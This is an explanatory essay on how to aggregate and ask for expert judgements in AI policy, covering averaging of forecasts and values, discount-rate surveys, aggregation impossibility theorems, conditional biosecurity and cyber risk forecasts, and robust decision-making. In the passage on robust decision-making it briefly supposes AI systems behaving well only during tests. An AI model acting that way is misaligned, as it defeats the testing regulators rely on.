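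Sometimes experts can help most by clarifying what the choices are. In 1940 British tribunals were deciding which men had a conscientious objection to fighting. The philosopher C. D. Broad, who denied that it was his job to tell people what to do, analysed the popular idea of conscience and found it extremely vague. He concluded that nobody could perform the tribunals' task satisfactorily, and that this was a strong reason not to have them. His analysis didn't settle whether the state should exempt such men, but it changed what supporters of exemptions had to defend. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, likewise argues that moral philosophers can help people make more informed choices, but adds that people may still disagree about how much weight each advantage and disadvantage deserves.

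A survey can show what a group of experts values, but not whether they are right. For example, it might find that 70 percent of a panel consider a 1 percent risk of disaster unacceptable. A minister who reads that result can ask the members for their reasons and judge whether those reasons are convincing. She can also put the same question to the people who would bear the risk.

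## What goes wrong when differing values are averaged

Reading every panelist's reasons would take a minister a long time, so organisers usually give her one figure, such as the mean or median answer. There is a good mathematical argument for doing this when the experts are estimating a fact, but it doesn't apply to values. When experts differ about both facts and values, averaging their answers can lead to the rejection of a policy that all of them support.

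### Why averaging helps with facts

Suppose two forecasters estimate a number that turns out to be 30. One says 20 and the other says 50, so their errors are 10 and 20. Their mean is 35, which is off by only 5 because one guess was too low and the other too high.

The general rule uses squared errors. If *t* is the true value, *m* is the mean of *n* estimates and *xᵢ* is one person's estimate, then

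(*m* − *t*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *t*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *m*)².

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. For the two forecasters, this is 250 − 225 = 25. The proof starts by splitting each person's error into the difference between their estimate and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms disappear because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

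The spread is never negative, so by this measure the mean is always at least as accurate as the average member of the group. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) warns that people sometimes wrongly conclude from the rule that diverse groups are more accurate. That follows only if the groups being compared have the same average error, and adding people with unusual views can raise the average error as well as the spread.

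Averaging helps much less when everyone errs in the same direction. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the experts' median forecast for the price of green hydrogen was $4 too low and the superforecasters' was $3 too low. The mean of the two forecasts has a squared error of 12.25, hardly better than the average of their individual squared errors, 12.5.

Averaging helps modestly with questions of fact and takes almost no effort. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, checked almost 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists. The mean beat most of the forecasters in fewer than 70 percent of the sets, and all of them in fewer than 2 percent. When forecasts of national output were more spread out, the errors also tended to be larger, probably because some quantities are harder to predict than others.

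### No common target

The rule above is algebra, so it holds for any number *t*. But the distance from *t* is an error only if everyone was trying to estimate *t*. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) includes this condition in its definition of accuracy, the average squared distance from the quantity being predicted.

Nadia and Tom disagreed about releasing a model. Nadia thought a missed disaster would be 19 times as bad as a needless delay, and Tom thought 99 times. These numbers describe their own values rather than estimate a shared true value, so if each reported them correctly, there are no errors for averaging to cancel. The mean, 59, differs from each of their answers by 40.

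The result also depends on which numbers the organiser averages. Nadia's ratio implies a threshold of 5 percent for delaying a model, and Tom's implies 1 percent. The mean of those thresholds is 3 percent, but the mean ratio of 59 implies a threshold of about 1.7 percent. A model with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster would therefore be released if the organiser averages the thresholds, but delayed if the organiser averages the ratios.

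Forecasters face a similar choice of scale, but they can test several scales and see which gives the most accurate averages. Nobody can run that test on Nadia's and Tom's values. Someone who believes in moral truths may say that Nadia and Tom are both trying to find a correct ratio. The rule would then apply, but nobody could check whether that ratio lies between their answers or far above both.

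People can still defend an average as a fair compromise, but they have to choose which average to use. The mean minimizes the average squared distance from everyone's answers, while the median minimizes the average distance. If a third person joins and also says 19, the mean is about 46 and the median is 19. The choice depends on how much influence to give a person whose values are far from the others', which is itself a question about fairness.

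### The average of 1 and 7 percent

Economists have made large-scale attempts to average views about the far future. To compare costs today with later benefits, they use a discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year people have to wait for it. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *H* years is worth *e*^(−*rH*) times as much as the same benefit today. Economists call this fraction the discount factor.

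Suppose one economist recommends a discount rate of 1 percent and another recommends 7 percent. Their discount factors for a benefit in 100 years, meaning the share of its size that it is worth today, are 37 percent and 0.09 percent. Averaging the rates gives 4 percent, at which the benefit is worth 1.8 percent of its size. Averaging the discount factors gives 18 percent, ten times as much. For a benefit of £10 billion, a government would pay up to £180 million now if it averaged the rates and up to £1.8 billion if it averaged the discount factors.

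The discount factor of the economist who prefers 1 percent makes up 99.8 percent of the total being averaged. The average is equivalent to a single rate of 1.7 percent over 100 years and 1.2 percent over 400. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the very long-run result a "dictatorship of the patient".

*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied this method to the views of 2,160 economists. Weitzman had asked them by email what real interest rate governments should use for projects that reduce climate change, and their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent. When he averaged the discount factors, the resulting rate fell steeply with time, even though he assumed that each economist believed in a constant rate. In Freeman and Groom's version of the calculation (*Positively gamma discounting*, 2014), the rate starts at 4 percent and falls to 2.4 percent over 100 years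 and 1.3 percent over 400. They add that the survey strongly influenced policy, and that Britain, France, Norway and Denmark now recommend lower rates for more distant benefits.

People who choose a high discount rate may still care about the distant future. An economist might choose one because she expects our descendants to be far richer than we are and thinks that poor people alive today have a stronger claim on the money. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* justifies giving patient people so much influence on the grounds that people with high discount rates have almost no interest in the distant future, so others can largely disregard their opinions about it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the economist, whose rate reflects her concern about who benefits, but the averaging method still gives her opinion little weight. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*,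 makes the more technical objection that no set of social preferences in the standard framework generally supports the method.

### Forecasts or ethics?

Freeman and Groom noticed that Weitzman's question had two reasonable readings. Respondents could take "interest rate" as a request for a forecast of what safe investments will earn, or take "should", in a question about climate change, as a request for an ethical view about what people owe to later generations. Weitzman had also invited them to go with their "gut feeling", so their answers may have mixed the two.

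If the economists were forecasting, their errors partly cancel, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. With *n* independent and unbiased experts, an average forecast of *r̄* and a standard deviation of σ in each expert's error, the right rate for a benefit in *H* years is approximately

*r̄* − σ²*H* / (2*n*).

Suppose the average is 4 percent and σ is 3 percentage points. With 12 experts, the rate for 100 years is about 3.6 percent. With 1,000 experts, it is almost exactly 4 percent, because hardly any uncertainty about the true rate remains.

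If the economists were stating ethical views, surveying another thousand would only measure their disagreement more precisely. In that case, averaging their discount factors is at least defensible, though Freeman and Groom call it contentious and note that a majority vote would select the median rate instead.

Real forecasters read the same papers and share mistakes, so Freeman and Groom also tried assuming that the 2,160 economists together knew no more than 12 independent experts. They then calculated the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton. It was $5.35 if the economists' answers were forecasts and $15.93 if they were ethical views, in which case Weitzman's method applies. The same answers therefore support a carbon price about three times as high if they are ethical views, and there is no way to tell from the answers whether they are.

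### Taking the discount rate apart

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked about the components separately. They approached 627 academics who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numbers. Most of the questions followed a textbook formula called the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = δ + η × *g*.

Here δ is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less just because it comes later, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Forecasters can estimate *g*, but δ is a value judgement, and η can represent either a value judgement about inequality or a fact about how people behave.

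The experts' median for δ was 0.5 percent, though the most common answer was zero and some went as high as 8 percent. Their median growth forecast was 1.6 percent, and their median for η was 1. Putting these medians into the formula gives a discount rate of 2.1 percent, but when Drupp and colleagues applied the formula to each expert's own answers, the median rate was 3 percent. A benefit in 100 years is worth about 12 percent of its size at the lower rate and 5 percent at the higher one. Separating the components therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the result still depends on whether the organiser takes the median before or after combining them.

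Most of the experts did not follow the formula. When Drupp and colleagues asked what rate to use, the median answer was 2 percent, and only 36 experts gave the figure that their other answers implied. About 80 percent thought that both ethics and forecasts of financial returns should influence the rate. Those who gave ethics more weight recommended lower rates, and the extremes differed by about two percentage points.

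Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed way to combine such opinions. They recommend 2 percent partly because 77 percent of the experts would find it acceptable. Wide acceptance is a better reason to choose a compromise than its being in the middle, but it can hide a disagreement. For example, two experts might both set η at 1 and recommend 2 percent, though one has a δ of zero and expects growth of 2 percent, while the other has a δ of 1.5 percent and expects growth of 0.5 percent. If both learn that growth will be 0.5 percent, the first should lower her rate to 0.5 percent and the second should keep his at 2 percent. She would then value a benefit in 100 years at 61 percent of its size, and he would value it at 14 percent. In another survey, Nesje, one of Drupp's co-authors, found that economists and philosophers broadly agreed in some areas but gave distinctly different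 reasons.

### A policy that everyone supports and the averages reject

Vera and Hugo are considering a universal basic income, and they disagree about the future as well as about what is good. Vera thinks there is a 90 percent chance that machines will soon do most work. She would welcome the payments in that case and rates them +1, compared with zero for doing nothing. If people are still needed at work, she thinks it unfair to pay those who could work but choose not to, and rates the policy −3. She therefore expects

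0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6.

Hugo puts the chance of mass automation at 10 percent. If it doesn't happen, he wants people to be able to refuse bad jobs and rates the policy +1. If it does, he thinks a population living on government payments will have lost its independence, and rates it −3. He expects

0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.6.

Both people support the policy. An organiser then averages their beliefs and their values separately. The average probability of automation is 50 percent, and the average value of the policy is −1 whether or not automation comes. The policy therefore scores −1, so an organiser who relied on the averages would reject it despite both people's support.

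If the organiser had averaged their final scores instead, the result would have been +0.6. But each person's score multiplies their values by their own probabilities, so averaging the scores gives Vera's values nine times the weight of Hugo's in a future with mass automation, and the reverse in a future without it. The group's view of what is good would then depend on which future arrived.

Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If Vera counts for 90 percent and Hugo for 10, the averaged beliefs and values give the policy a score just above zero, so the group accepts it. But with the same weights, the group would reject a riskier policy whose bad outcome each of them rates at −8 instead of −3. It would expect a loss of about 1.2, even though Vera and Hugo would each expect a gain of 0.1.

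### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved that this is a general problem. They considered groups that choose whatever has the highest expected value, and imposed four conditions:

1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
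3. If all members give the same probability, the group adopts it.
4. The group never chooses an option when all members prefer another.

Only dictatorial procedures satisfy all four conditions, meaning that the group takes its beliefs from one member and ignores everyone else's. The fourth condition is a version of the Pareto principle, which economists usually regard as the least controversial requirement for a group.

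In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993, published in a journal in 1995) reached a similar result without requiring the group to settle its beliefs and values separately. He assumed the Pareto principle and that the group, like its members, satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a rational person acts as if she had one set of probabilities and one set of values. If the members' beliefs and values vary enough, the group has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, the group must also prefer an option that some members prefer and none oppose, and then even copying one member's probabilities or values cannot satisfy the assumptions.

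The stronger result does not apply if all members share the same values or the same probabilities. Someone running a survey can therefore pool the forecasts of people who want the same things, or look for a compromise between the values of people who agree on the forecasts. The conflict arises when people differ about both, as experts on AI policy usually do.

According to Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, most writers would resolve the conflict between the Pareto principle and the requirement that the group be rational by dropping the Pareto principle. A group may then reject what everyone in it wants, but Mongin argues that some unanimous preferences deserve no deference.

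### Spurious unanimity

Mongin calls unanimity "spurious" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country that could get a free bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience without changing much. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

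Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each rates winning at +1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Each therefore expects a gain of at least 0.1, but they can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 percent. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

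Vera and Hugo's agreement has the same weakness. If they agreed on the probability of mass automation, Vera would support the basic income only if that probability were above 75 percent, and Hugo only if it were below 25 percent. Between those figures, both would oppose the policy. No single probability would lead both to support it, so they both support it only because they disagree about how likely automation is. Whether or not mass automation happens, one of them will get +1 and the other −3.

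A defender of unanimity could reply that nobody knows the right probability, and that adults may bet with each other even though they can't both win. This is a good reason to let Vera and Hugo bet their own money, but a weaker reason for a government to adopt a policy that also affects people who took no part in the bet. Mongin distinguishes respect for preferences from respect for democratic decisions. If citizens vote unanimously for a bridge, their government may have the authority to build it, even if the bridge is a bad idea.

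Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees on the facts. In another version of his story, everybody knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both favor the bridge overall. This argument is less convincing, because nobody is mistaken about what will happen and everyone will be better off by their own standards. Most political compromises and most trades are like this.

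Gilboa and colleagues propose a better condition, which requires society to respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities of the outcomes involved, even if their values differ. They prove that a rational group can satisfy this weaker condition, and that the group's probabilities and values must then both be weighted averages of its members'. Under this condition, a group that weights Vera and Hugo equally may reject the basic income, because they disagree about the chance of automation.

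### Even shared beliefs can mislead

Mongin also found a problem with averaging probabilities, even where values play no part. Suppose 10 percent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An organiser asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Both drew white, so each thinks the number is even only if the other drew white too. Both therefore answer 10 percent, and the average is 10 percent. But someone who drew a black ball would have answered 90 percent, so the organiser can work out that both balls were white and that the true answer is 100 percent.

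The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and then answer again. This is an argument for the repeated rounds of a Delphi study, since an average of first answers can fail to reflect the experts' combined knowledge.

A simple average can also conflict with the normal rules for learning from evidence. Suppose two experts give a claim 90 and 10 percent, and then see a result that both consider nine times as likely if the claim is true. They move to 98.8 and 50 percent, which average about 74. But averaging their original opinions to 50 percent and then updating on the result gives 90. Multiplying the experts' odds and taking the square root leads to 90 percent whether the opinions are combined before or after the experts see the result. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under a few mild conditions, a group can have consistent preferences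 and also learn from evidence correctly only if it averages values in the ordinary way but combines beliefs geometrically, as in this example.

*Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) argues that forming a group's beliefs is a problem about knowledge, while forming its values is a problem about ethics, so there is no reason to expect the same theorem to solve both.

### The median AI expert

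Surveys of AI experts often report medians, which limit the effect of a few extreme answers but don't separate predictions from values when a question mixes the two. Suppose three experts are deciding whether a company should release a model. Each estimates the probability that the model will cause a disaster and sets the highest probability she would accept.

| | Probability of disaster | Highest acceptable probability | Verdict |
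|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 0.5% | Hold back |
| Expert B | 3% | 5% | Release |
| Expert C | 10% | 8% | Hold back |
| Median | 3% | 5% | Release |

Two of the three would hold the model back, but the median probability is below the median limit, so a decision based on the medians would be to release it. An organiser who published only the verdicts would report a majority for holding back. Readers would not learn that A is strict about a small risk, while C is more tolerant but expects a large one. If further testing convinced all three that the risk was 3 percent, C would change sides and the majority would favour release.

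A minister who saw only the majority verdict could not tell how dangerous the experts thought the model was. She could take their median estimate of 3 percent, with the usual doubts about such forecasts, and compare it with a limit that the government had chosen. She has no similar reason to adopt the experts' median limit of 5 percent, which reflects only how much risk three people happen to tolerate.

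Value judgements can affect a median even when organisers ask only for a probability. The two experts who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25 and 5 percent expected the same future, and disagreed only about whether a comfortable life under AI control counts as a catastrophe. Their average is 15 percent, which neither expert would estimate under either definition. A reader would probably mistake the gap for a disagreement about what AI will do, and hope that more research would narrow it.

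## What to ask experts when they cannot settle the matter

A minister who distrusts the median expert forecast still has to make decisions, and experts still know more about AI than she does. They can help her more if she asks what would probably follow from each of her choices, and how much of the answer is guesswork, than if she asks what will happen or what she should do.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

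A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming some event happens or a government adopts some policy. The organiser describes the condition precisely and asks experts for the probability with and without it. Questions about whether the policy is desirable belong in a separate part of the survey, as in Karger and colleagues' study of economists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

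| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies stop users from bypassing safeguards, and sellers of synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows show what the experts think the safeguards would achieve. A minister can use these estimates without knowing when AI will reach that level. This helps because most participants got the timing wrong. They expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

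The risk did not necessarily rise to 1.5 percent that month. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast for a very similar event in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the condition had been met. They were a different group, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But people who imagine a future achievement may give it more weight than people who have lived with it for a few months.

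The virology test may also have been a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory. In a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks useful for making a virus. Of those who could use mid-2025 language models, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the epidemic risk, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged.

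A more basic problem is that a conditional forecast needn't show what a policy causes. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes a form of government that would rely on such forecasts. Voters would say what they want, officials would measure national welfare afterwards, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a decision also reveals something about the circumstances in which it was made.

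Suppose a pause in AI development would always halve the risk of a serious accident. If warning signs appear, the pause cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10, and if they don't, from 2 percent to 1. Warning signs are as likely as not. The government would pause in 90 percent of the futures that have them and in 10 percent of those that don't. An accurate forecaster would then give these answers:

- risk if the government pauses: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 percent
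- risk if it doesn't: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 percent

The pause seems to more than double the risk because governments mostly pause when things already look dangerous. Hanson gave a similar warning in 2013 about decision-makers who know things that speculators don't. Survey organisers can reduce the problem by telling experts to assume that the government chose by lot, or acted on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to new evidence. These assumptions are rather unrealistic, but they let the experts answer the minister's question.

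Paying experts for accuracy becomes riskier when their forecasts decide the policy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites research by Othman and Sandholm on markets used to make decisions, where a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can sometimes profit by getting a worse option chosen.

### Many small questions or one large one

Conditional questions can still be too broad to answer well. Someone estimating next year's damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks must think about criminals, software, defences and money all at once. Organisers can split the question into parts, ask about each and combine the answers mathematically, as nuclear engineers do.

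The post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* (2026) describes how SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, tried to estimate the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. The group multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It breaks down the chance of success by stage of the attack. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each part, discussed their answers and estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the group also tested language models as a cheaper substitute.

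Estimates for the individual steps of a cyberattack can be useful even if the estimate of total damage is wrong. Attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges on a computer than moving from one computer to the next. According to the estimates, the opposite was true for attackers with the best AI of late 2025. A company can use this comparison to decide which defence to strengthen without believing the figure for total damage.

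In the comments, a critic whom the modellers call Fabien argued that organisers would get better estimates by showing cybersecurity experts everything the AI model can do and then asking them directly about annual damage. Unlike a fixed chain of multiplications, an expert who thinks about the whole problem can allow for criminals launching many more attacks once these become profitable, and for victims improving their defences.

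The modellers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that consensus on these questions was easier to reach. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, because if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the parts, and the consensus hides that disagreement. The modellers answered that experts who disagree about the total may just be picturing different attacks, which a detailed scenario prevents.

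Fabien's objection is strongest where the parts depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five stages and experts give AI a 50 percent chance of managing each. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. But if the experts say 50 percent because they can't tell whether the AI is good at hacking (90 percent at every stage) or bad at it (10 percent at every stage), the chance of success is about 30 percent. That is about nine times higher, even though the experts gave the same five answers. SaferAI assumes independence in its models and lists this as an open problem. Jackson and colleagues add that a model with ten parts has 45 pairs that might be related, so asking about every pair soon becomes impractical.

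The modellers cited older research in favour of narrow questions, but conceded that it might not apply to their models and that they hadn't compared narrow questions with direct ones. They would like to use both. An organiser could ask the direct question first, so that the narrow ones don't influence the answer, then ask the narrow ones and show each expert how far her direct answer differs from the total they imply. If one figure is 3 percent and the other is 30, her explanation of the difference will probably be more useful than either number.

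Some totals are too uncertain to be worth calculating. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, recommends estimating risk numerically where modelling is possible. Where the error bars would be unacceptably large, it advises describing possible harms systematically and conveying the level of risk without numbers.

### Showing the disagreement

More simply, organisers can publish all of the answers they receive to any of these questions. In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, a quarter of the participants put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. Those groups differ by at least a factor of 200, which the median of 0.3 percent does not show. A minister who sees only the median might order modest precautions that hardly anyone on the panel considers right.

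A useful report would list every anonymous answer with the type of expert who gave it and their reasons. A minister could then see whether the high estimates depend on a capability that a later trial failed to find. She could also ask her own advisers to check the reasons, which they couldn't do if the report gave only numbers.

The true answer can fall outside the range of forecasts, though. Before the laboratory trial's results came out, the median superforecaster expected 16 percent of novices with language models to complete the tasks, the median virologist expected 40 percent, and the median biosecurity expert was in between. The result was 5.2 percent, below all three medians.

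A narrower spread doesn't always mean better knowledge. The forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results. Some may have learned something, and others may have moved towards the group. Publishing the full list of forecasts also lets politicians quote whichever end suits them. An organiser can't prevent that, but opponents can use the list to point it out.

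### Belief and Plausibility

Two experts can both give a probability of 10 percent for very different reasons. One may have studied the question thoroughly, while the other has hardly any evidence and picks a number because she has to say something. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking for two other numbers that would show the difference.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so as many as four could have one, and he calls this 4/6 Plausibility. An estimate based only on the sides you have seen would be 1/3, which falls between the two. The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you turned them over, both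 would equal the ordinary probability.

The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, an established alternative to ordinary probability. An expert divides her confidence, which totals 1, among evidence for an outcome (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*, the share that doesn't count against the outcome.

Suppose two experts are judging whether a new model will cause a disaster. The first has little evidence, while the second thinks she has examined everything relevant. Lohn converts their answers to ordinary probabilities with the formula *C* / (*C* + *N*).

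| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Second expert | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An ordinary survey would record 10 percent for both experts. The extra numbers show that more testing could change the first expert's mind a lot. If testers examined half of what she doesn't know and found only reassuring evidence, her Plausibility would fall from 55 to 30 percent.

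Lohn applies this to the 2023 project on AI risk, using probabilities of 0.1 percent for the sceptics and 25 percent for the worried participants. He shows that both groups could have a Belief of 0.05 percent if the sceptics had much more evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group mostly felt ignorant. He doesn't think this is what happened, since the groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too. But nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to ignorance.

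When organisers combine several experts, the results of Lohn's method vary widely with the rule they use and how they treat each expert's remaining confidence, which he calls an important shortcoming. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, the standard rule gives a combined Belief of 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2 percent, and a rival rule gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. Lohn also admits that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability, because both are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

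The main objection is that the minister must still choose. Say a precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 8 percent. The first expert's Belief, 5 percent, is below that line, and her Plausibility, 55 percent, is above it. A minister who acts only on Belief will ignore every danger that nobody has studied, while one who acts only on Plausibility could ban almost any new technology, because people know little about new technologies. If she chooses a point in between, she has to decide how much to fear the unknown, and she can't settle that from the experts' evidence. With an ordinary probability of 10 percent, she would have known to take the precaution, however shaky the basis for that number.

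Lohn seems right to recommend that we keep asking experts for probabilities and ask his questions as well. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is most useful for deciding whether to pay for more research before acting. If the decision cannot wait, the minister needs a different kind of help.

### Plans that don't depend on one forecast

Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed for deep uncertainty, starts with policies rather than forecasts. Analysts list the rival models that experts defend and work out how each policy would perform under each model. They then look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them, find the conditions in which it would fail, and try to improve it.

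In this example, experts disagree about whether AI will remain a modest tool, become powerful but controllable, or become powerful and hard to control. Each policy has an invented score for each future, and higher is better. A policy's "regret" is how far its score falls below that of the best policy for the same future.

| Policy | Modest tool | Powerful, controllable | Powerful, hard to control | Largest regret |
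|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 | 100 | −200 | 200 |
| Compulsory tests, with power to halt a release | 45 | 85 | −20 | 20 |
| Ten-year pause | 30 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Compulsory testing scores within 20 points of the best policy in each of the three futures, though it is never the best itself. It also has the highest expected score for anyone who gives the third future a probability between about 8 and 43 percent, whatever probabilities they give the other two. Two experts who put the third future at 10 and 40 percent therefore don't need to agree on the number to make this decision.

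The method doesn't settle every disagreement. The median sceptic in 2023 put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. If she gives the third future that probability, she will prefer no new rules, and she can fairly complain that the table gives her opponents' future as much attention as her own. The scores also depend on value judgements. A minister who cares greatly about future generations might multiply the third column by 100. Testing would then score 2,000 points less than a pause in that future, and the pause would have the smallest regret. Even with the original scores, someone who cared only about the worst outcome would choose the pause, because its lowest score is zero. The table also covers only the futures that somebody thought of.

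Experts can help by identifying when a policy would fail. They might warn, for example, that compulsory testing fails if AI systems behave well only during tests, and the minister could respond by adding inspections after release. The rival models may sometimes even rank the policies in the same order. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about annual damage but agree on which measures would reduce it most. That agreement is often enough to guide sensible spending, but it doesn't show that a risk is acceptable.

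### One rule, several reasons

People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this to researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its distant dangers. They call it an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law, and give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example.

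For AI, they suggest rules against machine-made disinformation. One supporter may want to protect the next election, while another may think a misinformed society will be less able to handle much more powerful AI later. An organiser can look for such agreements by showing experts a draft rule instead of a theory. The organiser can then ask whether they could accept it and what would make them withdraw their support.

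These agreements can resemble the false agreement between Vera and Hugo, who both supported a basic income because they expected opposite futures. Agreement on a disinformation rule is sounder, since both of its supporters' reasons could be correct. An organiser can tell the cases apart by asking each person whether they would still support the policy if the other were right about the facts, to which Vera and Hugo would both have to answer no.

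Stix and Maas recognise several limits. People who never discussed their reasons may not know when their agreement will end. If the first supporter later wants to exempt small websites and the second wants to cover private research models, they can't settle the matter from the original bargain. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be too vague to act on. Almost everyone can agree that developers should be "responsible", but a company can't tell from that which tests to run. Experts should therefore agree on something as specific as a named test or a reporting deadline.

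### Who decides what is acceptable

None of these methods can settle how much risk a government should accept or whose interests it should put first. The government could survey the public on these questions, which is quick and shows how opinions differ. For example, a government that consulted only economists about guaranteed federal jobs would have missed how popular the idea is with the public. But respondents may never have thought about the question before, and its wording can affect their answers.

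Citizens' assemblies and the smaller citizens' juries give people time to think. Organisers choose members partly by lot so that they resemble the population, let them question experts and ask for recommendations after several days. In 2019 two English juries of 18 people considered whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions if this made the systems less accurate. In two medical cases the jurors preferred accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Britain's data protection regulator drew on their views in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. That achievement is modest, but the juries answered a question of value and gave different answers for different uses. A general survey question about "explainable AI" would not have shown those differences.

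A company can consult the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about as capable. But the organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, so the exercise didn't settle the hardest disagreements. In both cases the people who asked the questions also decided how to use the answers.

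Legislatures can impose an answer. Jackson and colleagues report that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That works out at $20 million per death, compared with $100,000 in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks. Voters who dislike the threshold can remove the legislators who set it, though legislators are no better than researchers at calculating one.

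The California law leaves part of the value question to companies, which must define and assess their own risk thresholds and publish the results. The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some uses as an "unacceptable risk". Neither law is proof that its limits are right. Experts can tell legislators what a limit would cost and which systems it would cover, and can later report whether companies found a way around it.

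### Should AI scientists seek a consensus?

Legislators would find this advice easier to use if scientists gave it jointly. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that no established body organizes such joint advice on AI, and that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, should try. He suggests starting small, with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with audience surveys before and after.

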